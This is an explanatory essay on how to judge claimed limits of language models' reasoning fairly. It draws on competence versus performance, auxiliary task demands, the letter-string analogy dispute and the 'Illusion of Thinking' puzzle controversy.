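# How to test claimed limitations of language models' reasoning and generalisation fairly

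## What does it mean to say that a language model cannot reason or generalise?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text. The probabilities come from training, which gradually adjusts the program's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Almost all modern language models use a neural network design called the transformer.

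Nobody writes the rules of logic or arithmetic into a language model, so researchers have to find out by experiment which abilities it has. They have often reported that language models cannot do some kind of reasoning, or cannot apply what they learned to new cases. Other researchers have disputed many of these reports, and they tend to argue more about what a failed test shows than about the data.

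A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A transformer that has to answer at once gets a single pass through its network. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) reviews theoretical work showing that one pass is too little for many problems whose steps depend on each other. Written steps go back in as input, so each one allows further computation. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long chain of thought before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. Users can often adjust how much such a model writes before answering, through a setting called reasoning effort.

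A model generalises when it succeeds on cases unlike those in its training data. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with addition. A giant table of memorised sums gives correct answers only for the sums it contains, while a general procedure for adding also works on new ones. A new sum may differ more or less from the training examples, in its digits, length or wording, so the claim that a model "does not generalise" is incomplete without a description of the cases it fails on.

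### Four claims of rising strength

The sentence "language models cannot do this" can stand for any of four claims:

1. This model failed this test in this set-up.
2. Current models fail it.
3. Every model of this type will fail it.
4. Failure is certain in principle.

A recent experiment helps to distinguish them. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tests whether models can keep track of an order. Each prompt describes a line of people by comparing neighbours ("Amy is in front of Bob"), with the comparisons shuffled, and then asks a yes/no question about the two people at the ends. Each problem has a twin with the same answer, in which some comparisons are worded the other way round ("Bob is behind Amy"). With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original questions right, where guessing would get about 50%. It answered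 both twins correctly in only 56.8% of the pairs with usable answers.

That is a result about one model in one set-up. To support it, a researcher needs to record the model version, prompts, settings and scoring rule, and to ask enough questions to rule out luck. These details are part of the claim because changing them can change the result. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "front" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy across all lengths fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while that of Qwen3.5-27B, a model from Alibaba, rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. The set-up also includes any harness, the software around a model that builds its prompts, calls tools and manages its memory, because a model that fails alone may pass with a good harness.

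A claim about current models needs more. Someone has to test the strongest models available on a stated date, under conditions that let them do well. The six models in the main part of the ordering experiment ran with minimal reasoning effort, with thinking switched off, or (in the case of GPT-4.1) without being reasoning models at all. In a further run on the same kind of problem, a newer model, GPT-5.4, scored 77.1% with no reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort, averaged over lines of 4 to 1,024 people. Anyone who had read the GPT-4.1 figure as a fact about "today's models" would have been wrong by the evidence of the same paper. The difficulty did not vanish altogether: with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort got 94.0% of the originals right and only 65.0% of the twins. (That run also changed how the problems were presented, so length may not be the whole cause.)

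Failures by existing models, however many, cannot establish that every model of that type will fail. That claim also needs a reason to expect future models to fail, such as scores that stay flat as models grow, a training experiment in which a model sees plenty of suitable examples and still does not learn the skill, or an account of the mechanism that blocks the skill. The claim must also specify the type of model, because dropping a qualifier can turn a claim about "transformers that answer without a chain of thought" into a much broader one about "transformers".

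To be certain that a language model cannot do something in principle, we need a proof whose assumptions match the systems and tasks in question. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes a case where the match was poor. Hahn proved in 2020 that the transformer's attention mechanism cannot handle certain nested structures of unlimited depth unless the network grows with the length of the input. Sentences do contain clauses within clauses, but the nesting in natural language has bounded depth, and Yao and colleagues showed a year later that transformers can process nested languages of that kind. Hahn's proof is still valid, but it has little bearing on the sentences that people use.

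### Competence and performance

The weakest of the four claims is only that a model *did not* do something. To infer from this that it *could not*, researchers borrow a distinction from linguistics. In 1965 Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in practice. For example, a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows how to conjugate "swim".

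*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines and illustrates it with examples from psychology. Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern for gravity, so an observer might conclude that they don't know unsupported things fall. Yet infants who watch a puppet show stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface. They may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

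Millière and Rathkopf define competence without referring to what a system "knows", which avoids a dispute about whether programs know anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can pass without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf think machine-learning researchers apply this distinction almost exclusively to successes. Researchers ask whether a high score came from memorised answers, but accept a low score as evidence that the model lacks the ability. But models can also be "wrong for the wrong reasons", for instance because a test makes an extra demand unrelated to the ability in question.

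Millière doubts that the distinction between competence and performance carries over fully to neural networks. Psychologists can trace many human errors to passing states such as fatigue and control for them, but a badly chosen test format is not quite the same thing. He finds a closer parallel in networks where several internal mechanisms compete. Nanda and colleagues studied one such case, small transformers that learned modular addition (adding numbers and keeping only the remainder, as on a clock face). These networks literally had competence without performance, because a general procedure for the task had formed inside them while memorised answers still kept their scores on new sums low. The scores improved once further training had removed the memorised answers.

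Evidence of that quality is rare. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) ranks experiments that intervene on a network's internal workings as the strongest evidence about its abilities. According to the book, most such experiments cover small models and narrow tasks, partly because they require access to a model's internal numbers. For the large commercial models that most disputes are about, researchers usually have to change the test conditions instead and see how the model's behaviour changes.

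"Ideal conditions" is also vague enough that someone defending a model could use the phrase to excuse any failure. The chimpanzee study suggests a way to prevent this. Anyone who says that an obstacle hid the ability should name the obstacle, remove it and test again. If the model still fails, that explanation becomes much less plausible.

Authors don't all mean the same thing by competence, either. Jiang and Zhai require correct answers across a whole family of problems, including longer ones and equivalent wordings. A single violation is enough to refute competence in this sense, but no finite test can certify it. GPT-5.4 falls short of this standard at ordering, even at high effort. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, its near-perfect scores on lines of up to 1,024 people are good but fallible evidence of a capacity it didn't show when run without reasoning effort. Both verdicts fit the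 same data, and a reader who sees only the word "competence" in a summary can't tell which meaning is intended.

### The dispute over the word "reasoning"

The meaning of "reasoning" is no more settled. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, surveyed definitions and found most of them close to "thinking about something in a logical and systematic way". One influential survey of the field defines reasoning by its use of evidence, argument and logic, but also includes an informal kind based on intuition and common sense. Højer argues that none of this describes what a transformer computes. A transformer maps a limited stretch of text to probabilities for the next token, and it is trained to match the data. This does not guarantee that two logically equivalent prompts will get the same continuation. He prefers to call the process "inference", in the statistical sense.

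The premises are sound, but they give the conclusion little support. A training objective does not determine what the trained network computes. The modular-addition networks, for example, learned from examples alone and still arrived at a general procedure. Højer's formal description, a process whose next state depends only on its current one, also fits any ordinary program that runs in finite memory, including a theorem prover. Millière and Rathkopf also warn about definitions that build in the human way of doing things. If reasoning by definition requires the mechanisms humans use, then machines cannot reason, and no test result could count for or against that claim.

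Loose wording can overstate or understate what language models can do. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) show how terms in this field keep both a narrow technical sense and a rich everyday one. Their example is the paper that popularised chains of thought. Its text leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning, but its title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Their concern is hype, but sceptics can also blur the two senses by reporting a low score on one kind of puzzle as "cannot reason", which the public takes to mean that the machine cannot think.

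Researchers who disagree about what "reasoning" means can still run the same experiment and agree on the outcome, provided the claim names the behaviour being tested. Højer, for example, proposes measuring how far a model's probabilities shift when someone rewrites the prompt without changing its logic, and how much probability the model gives to a conclusion that follows from its premises by a given rule. The twin questions in the ordering experiment test something close to the first measure.

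### How much one failure weighs

How much should a failed test change our view of whether a model has an ability, if we start out thinking it equally likely that it does or doesn't? Suppose that out of 200 models, 100 have the ability and 100 lack it, and that a model fails if it scores below an agreed threshold on the whole test. Of the models that lack the ability, 95 fail and the other five pass by luck or by using a shortcut.

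If the test is clumsy, and 60 of the 100 models that *have* the ability also fail for other reasons, there are 155 failures, 95 of them from models without the ability. A failure then raises the probability of inability only from 50% to about 61%. On a cleaner test, where only five of the able models fail, 95 of the 100 failures come from models without the ability, so the probability rises to 95%. The models without the ability behaved identically in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the rate at which able models fail.

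| Share of able models that fail | Probability of inability after a failure, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 15% |
| 5% | 95% | 68% |

Repeating a clumsy test does little to make up for its flaws, because the failures may share a cause. If ten failures each had an independent cause, they would raise the probability that the model lacks the ability being tested to about 99%. If one obstacle causes all ten, such as an output limit that cuts every answer short, they are hardly stronger evidence than a single failure.

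The second number can be large. GPT-5.4 got about 23% of the ordering questions wrong with no reasoning effort and 0.1% wrong at high effort, so nearly all of those errors were due to the effort setting. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) checked whether outputs contained an answer. In one set-up, with Qwen models on a mathematics test, only 398 of 450 did. A scorer who marks the other 52 wrong is counting missing answers as wrong answers.

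The rate at which models without the ability pass also needs checking, because it affects how strongly a pass indicates ability. The ordering questions have a shortcut. The person at the front of the line never appears behind anyone, so a model can get the answer from one well-chosen comparison and ignore the rest of the chain. If half of the models without an ability could pass a test that way, while 95% of the able ones passed, a pass would raise the probability of ability from 50% to only about 66%. Van Duijn and colleagues make the general point that neither passing nor failing a single test settles whether a model has a capacity.

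Disputes over claimed limitations are mostly about the second number or the scope of the claim. The scope needs a separate argument because the calculation concerns only the model that was tested. Even a well-supported 95% does not by itself justify a conclusion about a model released the following year, or about language models as a class.

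## Does the test demand something besides the ability in question?

A model that has an ability can still fail a test of it, often because the test also requires something else. Psychologists who study children call this extra requirement an auxiliary demand. For example, a child may fail a test because she doesn't understand the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply the idea to language models and informally describe a demand as a feature of a task that poses a challenge unrelated to the ability the task is meant to measure. Removing a demand is different from making a test easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic, whereas turning the same sums into a story adds a demand on reading.

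Auxiliary demands are part of a wider issue that psychologists call construct validity. A construct is an ability or trait that researchers cannot observe directly, such as grammatical knowledge, and a test is valid if it measures the construct. An auxiliary demand lowers validity because a bad score may reflect the demand rather than a lack of the ability.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a test of an ability always means lacking that ability. Their example is the mirror test, in which researchers put a visible mark on an animal and watch whether it uses a mirror to remove it. An animal might recognise itself but not care about the mark. They count a demand as auxiliary if it both worsens performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Experiments can settle whether a demand worsens performance, but whether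 it is independent depends on how the ability is defined, which people can disagree about.

### Two ways to test grammar

A researcher can test a model's grasp of grammar by showing it the sentences "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" and asking which is more grammatically correct, with "1" or "2" as the answer. Alternatively, the researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, each calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the higher probability. This second method doesn't require the model to interpret a question or match a sentence to a number.

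Hu and Frank ran both versions on 13 openly available models from five families. The models had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and none had been further trained to follow instructions. The materials included 650 sentence pairs sampled from a standard collection. In the question version, each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always answered "1" would score 50%.

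Comparing probabilities generally gave higher scores than the question version, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew, though the evidence for this was thin for grammar (p = 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). The Pythia and OLMo models scored about 50% on the question version at every size tested, so using that version alone would have revealed no sign of grammatical knowledge in them.

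The same pattern was clearer when models had to predict the last word of a passage (p = 0.005) and on number puzzles (p = 0.009), where Hu and Frank compared writing out an answer with choosing one from a list. On trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, the effect of model size on the gap was not statistically significant. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model on word prediction and the puzzles at ten points in its training. Signs of the ability appeared earlier in training with the less demanding version.

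In the puzzle result, some of the gap in the weakest models may come from guessing. By luck, a model that doesn't understand a puzzle will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but almost never write it out. The grammar comparison avoids this problem, since guessing gives 50% under both methods.

Hu and Frank couldn't include closed commercial models because the method needs token probabilities, which those models' interfaces did not supply. Their results are still a reason to be cautious about interpreting small models' failures, because extra demands seem to lower those models' scores the most.

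The fair version of the test depends on the claim. Answering a question about grammar is an extra demand if the claim is that a model is insensitive to grammar, but not if the claim is that it cannot judge sentences when asked.

### Analogies with a scrambled alphabet

A longer dispute, about analogies between strings of letters, concerns the same issue. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moved one place along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems and other analogies to people and to OpenAI's GPT-3. The model matched or beat the people in most settings. One of the other tasks used number puzzles called digit matrices. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in a replication with the same main title, confirmed the effects on that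 task with a different model, Mixtral-8x7B.

GPT-3 might have seen the alphabet, and perhaps similar puzzles, many times in training, so Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, invented a new alphabet and also tried steps of two letters instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, ran similar tests more systematically, using a method that Wu and colleagues had proposed in 2023.

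Wu and colleagues changed an assumption that normally holds and tested whether the model adapted. They called the changed problems counterfactual tasks. In base 9 arithmetic, for example, the digit 9 doesn't exist, 10 means nine, and 5 + 6 = 12. Someone who knows a general procedure for addition can adapt it, but memorised base-10 sums don't help. They also checked whether the model understood the new rule, because a model that doesn't will fail for that reason alone. For base 9, a researcher could ask the model which number follows 8.

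Lewis and Mitchell shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet and printed the new order with each problem. They also built two alphabets out of non-letter symbols, and tested 136 people and three OpenAI models. Averaged over all alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75.3% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well whatever the alphabet, while the models' scores dropped with shuffled letters and dropped further with symbols. To check comprehension, Lewis and Mitchell asked the models for the letter just after or before a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter at least 99% of the time and the previous one at least 93% of the time, even where letters had moved. It seemed to have understood the new alphabets but still got many of the analogies wrong.

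Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled problems require counting, which language models were known to do badly. They used a fully shuffled alphabet, in which, for example, the fourth to ninth letters were k w b f z t.

In one problem, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. Only the last letter changes, from v to m, which is two places later in the problem's reordered alphabet (v, g, m). The letter two places after f is t (f, z, t), so the answer is k w b t.

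Webb and colleagues gave this problem to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Nobody had told it to use code or that positions mattered, but it wrote a short program that numbered the alphabet from zero and looked up each letter. The first string became 12, 13, 14, 15 and the second 12, 13, 14, 17. The model concluded that the last position rises by two, so it looked up f, at position 6, and took the letter at position 8, t.

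GPT-4 did about as well as the people in Webb and colleagues' own study when it could use code, and far worse when it couldn't. But the 2024 comparison was flawed because plain GPT-4 was told to give only the answer, while the version with code could explain its steps. Writing out the reasoning might therefore have made the difference. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) added two conditions to address this in the published version of the paper. GPT-4 with a chain of thought did somewhat better than plain GPT-4, but worse than both the people and the version with code. The version that could run code did no better than plain GPT-4 when told not to use code.

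| Task for GPT-4, with a changed alphabet | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Name the next letter | at least 99% | Lewis and Mitchell |
| Say how many places apart two letters are | 10.8% | Webb and colleagues, 2025 |
| Solve the analogy, answer only | 21.7% | Webb and colleagues, 2025 |
| Solve it with the code-running version, told not to use code | 22.5% | Webb and colleagues, 2025 |
| Solve it with code | about 58% (70 of 120) | Webb and colleagues, 2024 |

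The rows are not strictly comparable, because the two teams used different releases of GPT-4 and only Webb and colleagues' analogies included steps of two letters.

### Is counting separate from the analogy?

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rejected the premise of the reply. They argued that solving the problem above doesn't require knowing that v is the sixteenth letter of the invented alphabet. It only requires understanding what "next" and "previous" mean in an unfamiliar order, which they had designed the shuffled alphabets to test. On this view, the supposed extra demand is part of the ability. They also noted that the creators of letter-string puzzles meant to keep arithmetic out of them.

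Millière and Rathkopf are more sympathetic to Webb and colleagues. They argue that even someone who never numbers the letters has to keep track of how many steps to take, and that people may do this with very little effort because they can look back at the printed alphabet. Being able to look back doesn't fully explain the difference, because the alphabet is also in the model's prompt, and a transformer can draw on any part of its prompt as it answers.

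The first two rows of the table show that GPT-4 could find the next letter but not the distance between two letters. To solve an analogy, it must work out how v and m are related and then apply that relation to f. Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension check covers only the simplest version of applying a relation. The 10.8% score on the distance question supports Webb and colleagues if working out the relation is "counting", but supports their critics if it is a central part of analogical reasoning. The score is also oddly low, since the distances ran only from −2 to 2 and random guessing among them would have scored higher. The question may have confused the model for some other reason.

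Besides counting, the code turned a puzzle about an unfamiliar alphabet into one about rising numbers, and number sequences are common in training data. Webb and colleagues anticipated this objection, and replied that people also solve strange problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did the recasting itself. That is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4 with code can solve these analogies. But the experiment changed both the counting and the unfamiliarity, so it can't show that counting alone had caused the failure.

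The errors GPT-4 made with code are evidence both for and against the counting explanation. On problems that required extending a sequence by a step of two, it got nine out of ten wrong, each time assuming a step of one without using code to measure it. In the tenth it did use code, and got the answer right. This pattern fits the explanation well. But even with code, GPT-4 got 34 of 40 problems wrong when it had to sort a scrambled sequence or repair one with a wrong letter, compared with 16 of 80 on the other four types. Lewis and Mitchell argue that numbering the letters is less useful for sorting and repairing. Of the 34 wrong answers, 22 fitted some simpler rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters, and people make errors of that kind too.

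Lewis and Mitchell's earlier results include more evidence against the counting explanation. People clearly outdid GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at removing a repeated letter, which requires no knowledge of alphabetical order, but had no clear advantage at adding the next letter, which does require it. If the models' only difficulty were with the order of the letters, the opposite result would be more likely.

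Their second paper also includes a test that uses no alphabet, the digit matrix. This is a three-by-three grid of numbers that follows a rule, with one cell left blank. In the original version the blank was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell put it in a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in nine cases out of nine, so it had understood the layout. Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected GPT-4's accuracy (79.2%), which suggests that unfamiliar material doesn't always lower it. The human advantage narrowed on harder letter strings. When problems combined the basic change with three further complications, such as reversed order or doubled letters, people got 26.0% right and GPT-4 got 19.5%.

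Webb and colleagues' results undermine the broad claim that GPT-4 cannot form and apply an analogy outside familiar material. Lewis and Mitchell's narrower finding survives: the GPT models they tested, answering directly, handled simple variations much less reliably than people did. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) describes a similar contrast, in which children and adults carried their knowledge over to unfamiliar domains and the models tested did not. The OpenAI models in the dispute date from 2022 to early 2024, and neither team tested a reasoning model. Their scores therefore can't tell us how a current model would do. (How much help from code or extra thinking a fair test should allow is a separate question.)

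### When one learned process masks another

The obstacle can also be inside the model. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a bilingual child who does badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way. They use the term mechanistic interference for cases where a neural network has learned a process that solves the problem, but another process disrupts it. The clearest case is the modular-addition networks, where further training removed the obstacle. But Zhong and colleagues found that even fully trained networks can contain several procedures for the same sums, and these procedures may interfere with one another.

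Something like this might explain the letter-string failures. Some of GPT-3's and GPT-4's wrong answers in Lewis and Mitchell's first study followed the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt. In the problem above, a model making this error might step from f to h. We would expect such errors if knowledge of the usual order were overriding a sound general procedure, but a model with no general procedure would make them too.

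The symbol alphabets provide a rough way to tell these apart. Symbols such as punctuation marks have no usual order to interfere, so scores should have risen if the familiar alphabet was the main obstacle, but they fell. This is only weak evidence against interference as the main explanation, because there were just 40 symbol problems, covering two of the six types, and the symbols may have introduced other difficulties. To show interference directly, researchers would have to find both processes inside the network and switch one off, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial model.

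### How to test a suspected demand

Removing a suspected demand and testing again tells us most when nothing else changes. The grammar experiment comes close to this, and closer than the code experiment, because its two methods used the same models and the same kinds of sentence pairs, with the same 50% chance of guessing right.

A cleaner version could give the model a tool that only reports how many places apart two letters are and which letter lies a given number of places on, so that the tool does the counting without turning the puzzle into numbers. If GPT-4 then solved the analogies, trouble with counting would be a much better explanation of its earlier failures than it is now. Lewis and Mitchell could still say that the tool was doing part of the analogy, because no experiment can settle what the word "analogy" should include. A second test could add the suspected demand to problems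 the model normally solves. If counting is the obstacle, analogies in the ordinary alphabet should become harder once they require larger steps.

One can easily name a new demand after every failure, as the moved blank in the digit matrices shows. A language model is trained to predict the next thing in the text, which is the answer when the blank comes last, but a blank in the middle requires it to go back and fill a gap. So perhaps GPT-4 could work out the rule and only had trouble with gaps.

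That explanation is plausible, but so far it's only a guess that fits a result we already know. It becomes useful once it predicts something new. For example, a researcher could leave the blank at the bottom right and add an unrelated sentence after the grid, so that the answer no longer continues the pattern directly. If the explanation is right, GPT-4's score should fall there too. If the score stays near 81%, the explanation has failed, and the next one offered in its place deserves more suspicion.

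Critics of a model should also say, before the test, what the ability consists of and what else the task requires. Hu and Frank recommend listing the likely demands when designing the test. If both teams had agreed beforehand on whether finding the distance between two letters was part of the analogy, the 10.8% result would have favoured one side.

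## Can the test be passed, and is a failure scored correctly?

A clear definition of the ability doesn't help if nobody could pass the test. If a puzzle has no solution, models will fail it whether or not they have the ability. In the earlier example of 200 models, a failure would leave the probability that a model lacks the ability at 50%, where it started. Careless scoring can cause a similar problem, because a program that checks answers may give the same zero to a wrong answer, a missing answer, an answer that stops halfway and a correct statement that the puzzle has no solution.

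All of these problems came up in a dispute that began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by researchers at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper reported that reasoning models' accuracy falls to zero once puzzles pass a certain size, and concluded that the models fail to develop general problem-solving skills and may be running into "fundamental barriers". It drew wide press coverage and several critical replies.

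### Four puzzles and a collapse

The experiment used puzzles that a researcher can make larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 (31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8, 1,023 for 10) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space, sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (N + 1)² − 1 (24 for N = 4) |
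| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too | 11 for three pairs, then rising roughly in line with N |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N stacked blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Rises roughly in line with N |

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models with and without extended thinking. They ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes and compared DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its standard model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator played through the model's list of moves and passed it if every move was legal and the list ended at the goal, even if the solution was longer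 than necessary.

On small puzzles, the standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds scored zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' collapse began at seven or eight disks.

The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until about the size at which they began to fail. Then they wrote less, even though they were mostly well below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues saw the drop as a sign of a basic limit on how much extra thinking can help.

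In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. His main objections were that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, that models cut long answers short, and that they did well when he asked for a program instead of a list of moves.

Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing in the reply. The news site The Decoder reported that he later told readers the paper was a joke filled with errors, and in a passage that appears in timkellogg.me's *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, he calls it "obvious satire". This is a reason to give little weight to experiments that only he ran, but it doesn't affect whether a puzzle has a solution, which anyone can check.

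### Puzzles with no solution

The River Crossing boat held two people when there were two or three pairs, and three people when there were more. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for which versions have a solution. At most three pairs can cross with a boat for two, and at most five with a boat for three. With a boat for four or more, any number of pairs can cross. So every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible.

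The puzzle can't be solved with six pairs. Once there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The group can start by sending actors ahead while all the agents wait on the left. At most three agents can then cross to join their actors, which puts three complete pairs on the right.

Now someone has to bring the boat back. An agent who went back alone would leave their actor among rival agents, and an actor who went back alone would arrive among rival agents. Unless all three agents go back and undo the progress, the boat has to carry one complete pair. That leaves two pairs on the right and four on the left. The four agents on the left don't fit in a boat for three, so the group can only keep sending one pair across and one pair back, without ever getting further.

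With five pairs, only three agents would be left at that point. They could cross together, and the actors could follow by themselves. By the same reasoning, k − 1 pairs are across when the boat returns, so the other N − (k − 1) agents must fit into k seats, which gives the general limit N ≤ 2k − 1.

Lawsen was therefore right about the impossible puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them from the revised version of their paper. He also claimed that models had received zeros for correctly identifying these puzzles as unsolvable, but he showed no output in which a model did so. The prompt contained the question of how the group should cross, but no instructions for when it couldn't.

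The collapse remained after the correction. Shojaee and colleagues replied that accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, with errors as early as the fourth move. The three-pair puzzle is solvable and takes 11 moves, too few for output length to explain the failure.

Their appendix also includes an attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the puzzle with just two pairs. The model rejected legal positions as illegal three times, overlooked a real violation in the third crossing of its final answer, and then declared the answer correct. The prompt contained a valid solution for two pairs, as an example of the answer format. We can't tell from a single attempt how often this happens, but it would be hard to blame this failure on an unfair test.

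Other reasoning models did better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, ten times each. It had little trouble when the boat held two people, and it reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst when the boat held three and there were four pairs or, especially, five.

The result with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the puzzle requires almost no planning when the boat has four seats. Two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the group can repeat this until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues similarly say in their reply that a boat for four changes the structure of the puzzle and makes it less suitable for testing planning. The result does show that a reasoning model can write about 200 correct moves in a row when the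 pattern is simple.

It also shows that the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. Five pairs in a boat for three are much harder than 100 pairs in a boat for four, because they are right at the limit of what is possible. (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that versions with more than five pairs and a boat for three are easier because they have more solutions. By their own rule, those versions have none.)

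### Did the models run out of room?

A Tower of Hanoi solution roughly doubles in length with each extra disk, so with enough disks it exceeds the output limit. The first version of Lawsen's reply assumed that the model had to rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. On that assumption, a model would use up its 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the collapse began.

Commenters pointed out that models write the long list only once, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. At about ten tokens per move, eight disks take roughly 2,600 tokens, 12 disks take 41,000 and 13 disks take 82,000. The final list therefore fits within the token limit for up to 12 disks, although 12 leaves little room for thinking. Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger sizes from their revised paper. The objection was right about those sizes, but the token limit can't explain failures at eight disks.

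In their reply, Shojaee and colleagues also pointed to where the first error occurred, which was too early for the model to have reached its output limit. With eight disks it was around move 40 of 255 (another passage in the same appendix puts it around move 50), and with ten disks it was typically within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, although it had got past move 100 with ten.

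The simulator recorded the type and position of each failure, but the published analysis covers only the position. If the simulator treated a list that breaks off early as failing where it ends, some of the reported "errors" could be places where the model stopped writing. Shojaee and colleagues also filtered out answers that didn't follow the requested format, without saying how many. We therefore can't tell how many abbreviated lists counted as failures and how many were filtered out.

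Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation more directly by splitting the puzzle into stages. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves, then started a new request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory, problems began at only four disks, often because the copies made legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

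Working in stages adds a demand, because the model has to continue a half-finished puzzle each time. A mistake in any stage still ruins the whole attempt. But each answer was far too short to approach the output limit, which is good evidence that the limit didn't cause the failures at eight disks.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move one disk at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each move, so the models didn't have to keep track of the disks themselves. The models failed on smaller puzzles this way than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they tended to get stuck in loops of positions they had already visited.

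These results come from single runs, and the move-by-move condition covers only the standard versions of the models, without extended thinking, so they are weak evidence about reasoning models. Su and colleagues repeated Lawsen's original assumption about length for the condition in which models wrote out the full solution. That assumption implied that a solution would exceed 64,000 tokens at seven or eight disks, but they set the limit at 30,000 tokens and no output reached it on puzzles of up to eight disks.

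Long lists also give a model more chances to make small errors. To check whether random sampling caused the failures, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with normal random sampling it solved 18.2% of attempts with eight disks and collapsed at nine. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can make errors without randomness, and *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the Hanoi collapse to an accumulation of small errors.

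### Models that stop early

A model may also stop long before it reaches the limit. Lawsen quotes an output that another user posted on Twitter, in which a model working on Tower of Hanoi wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". He took this to explain the collapse below 12 disks, but one quotation can't show how often models stopped this way.

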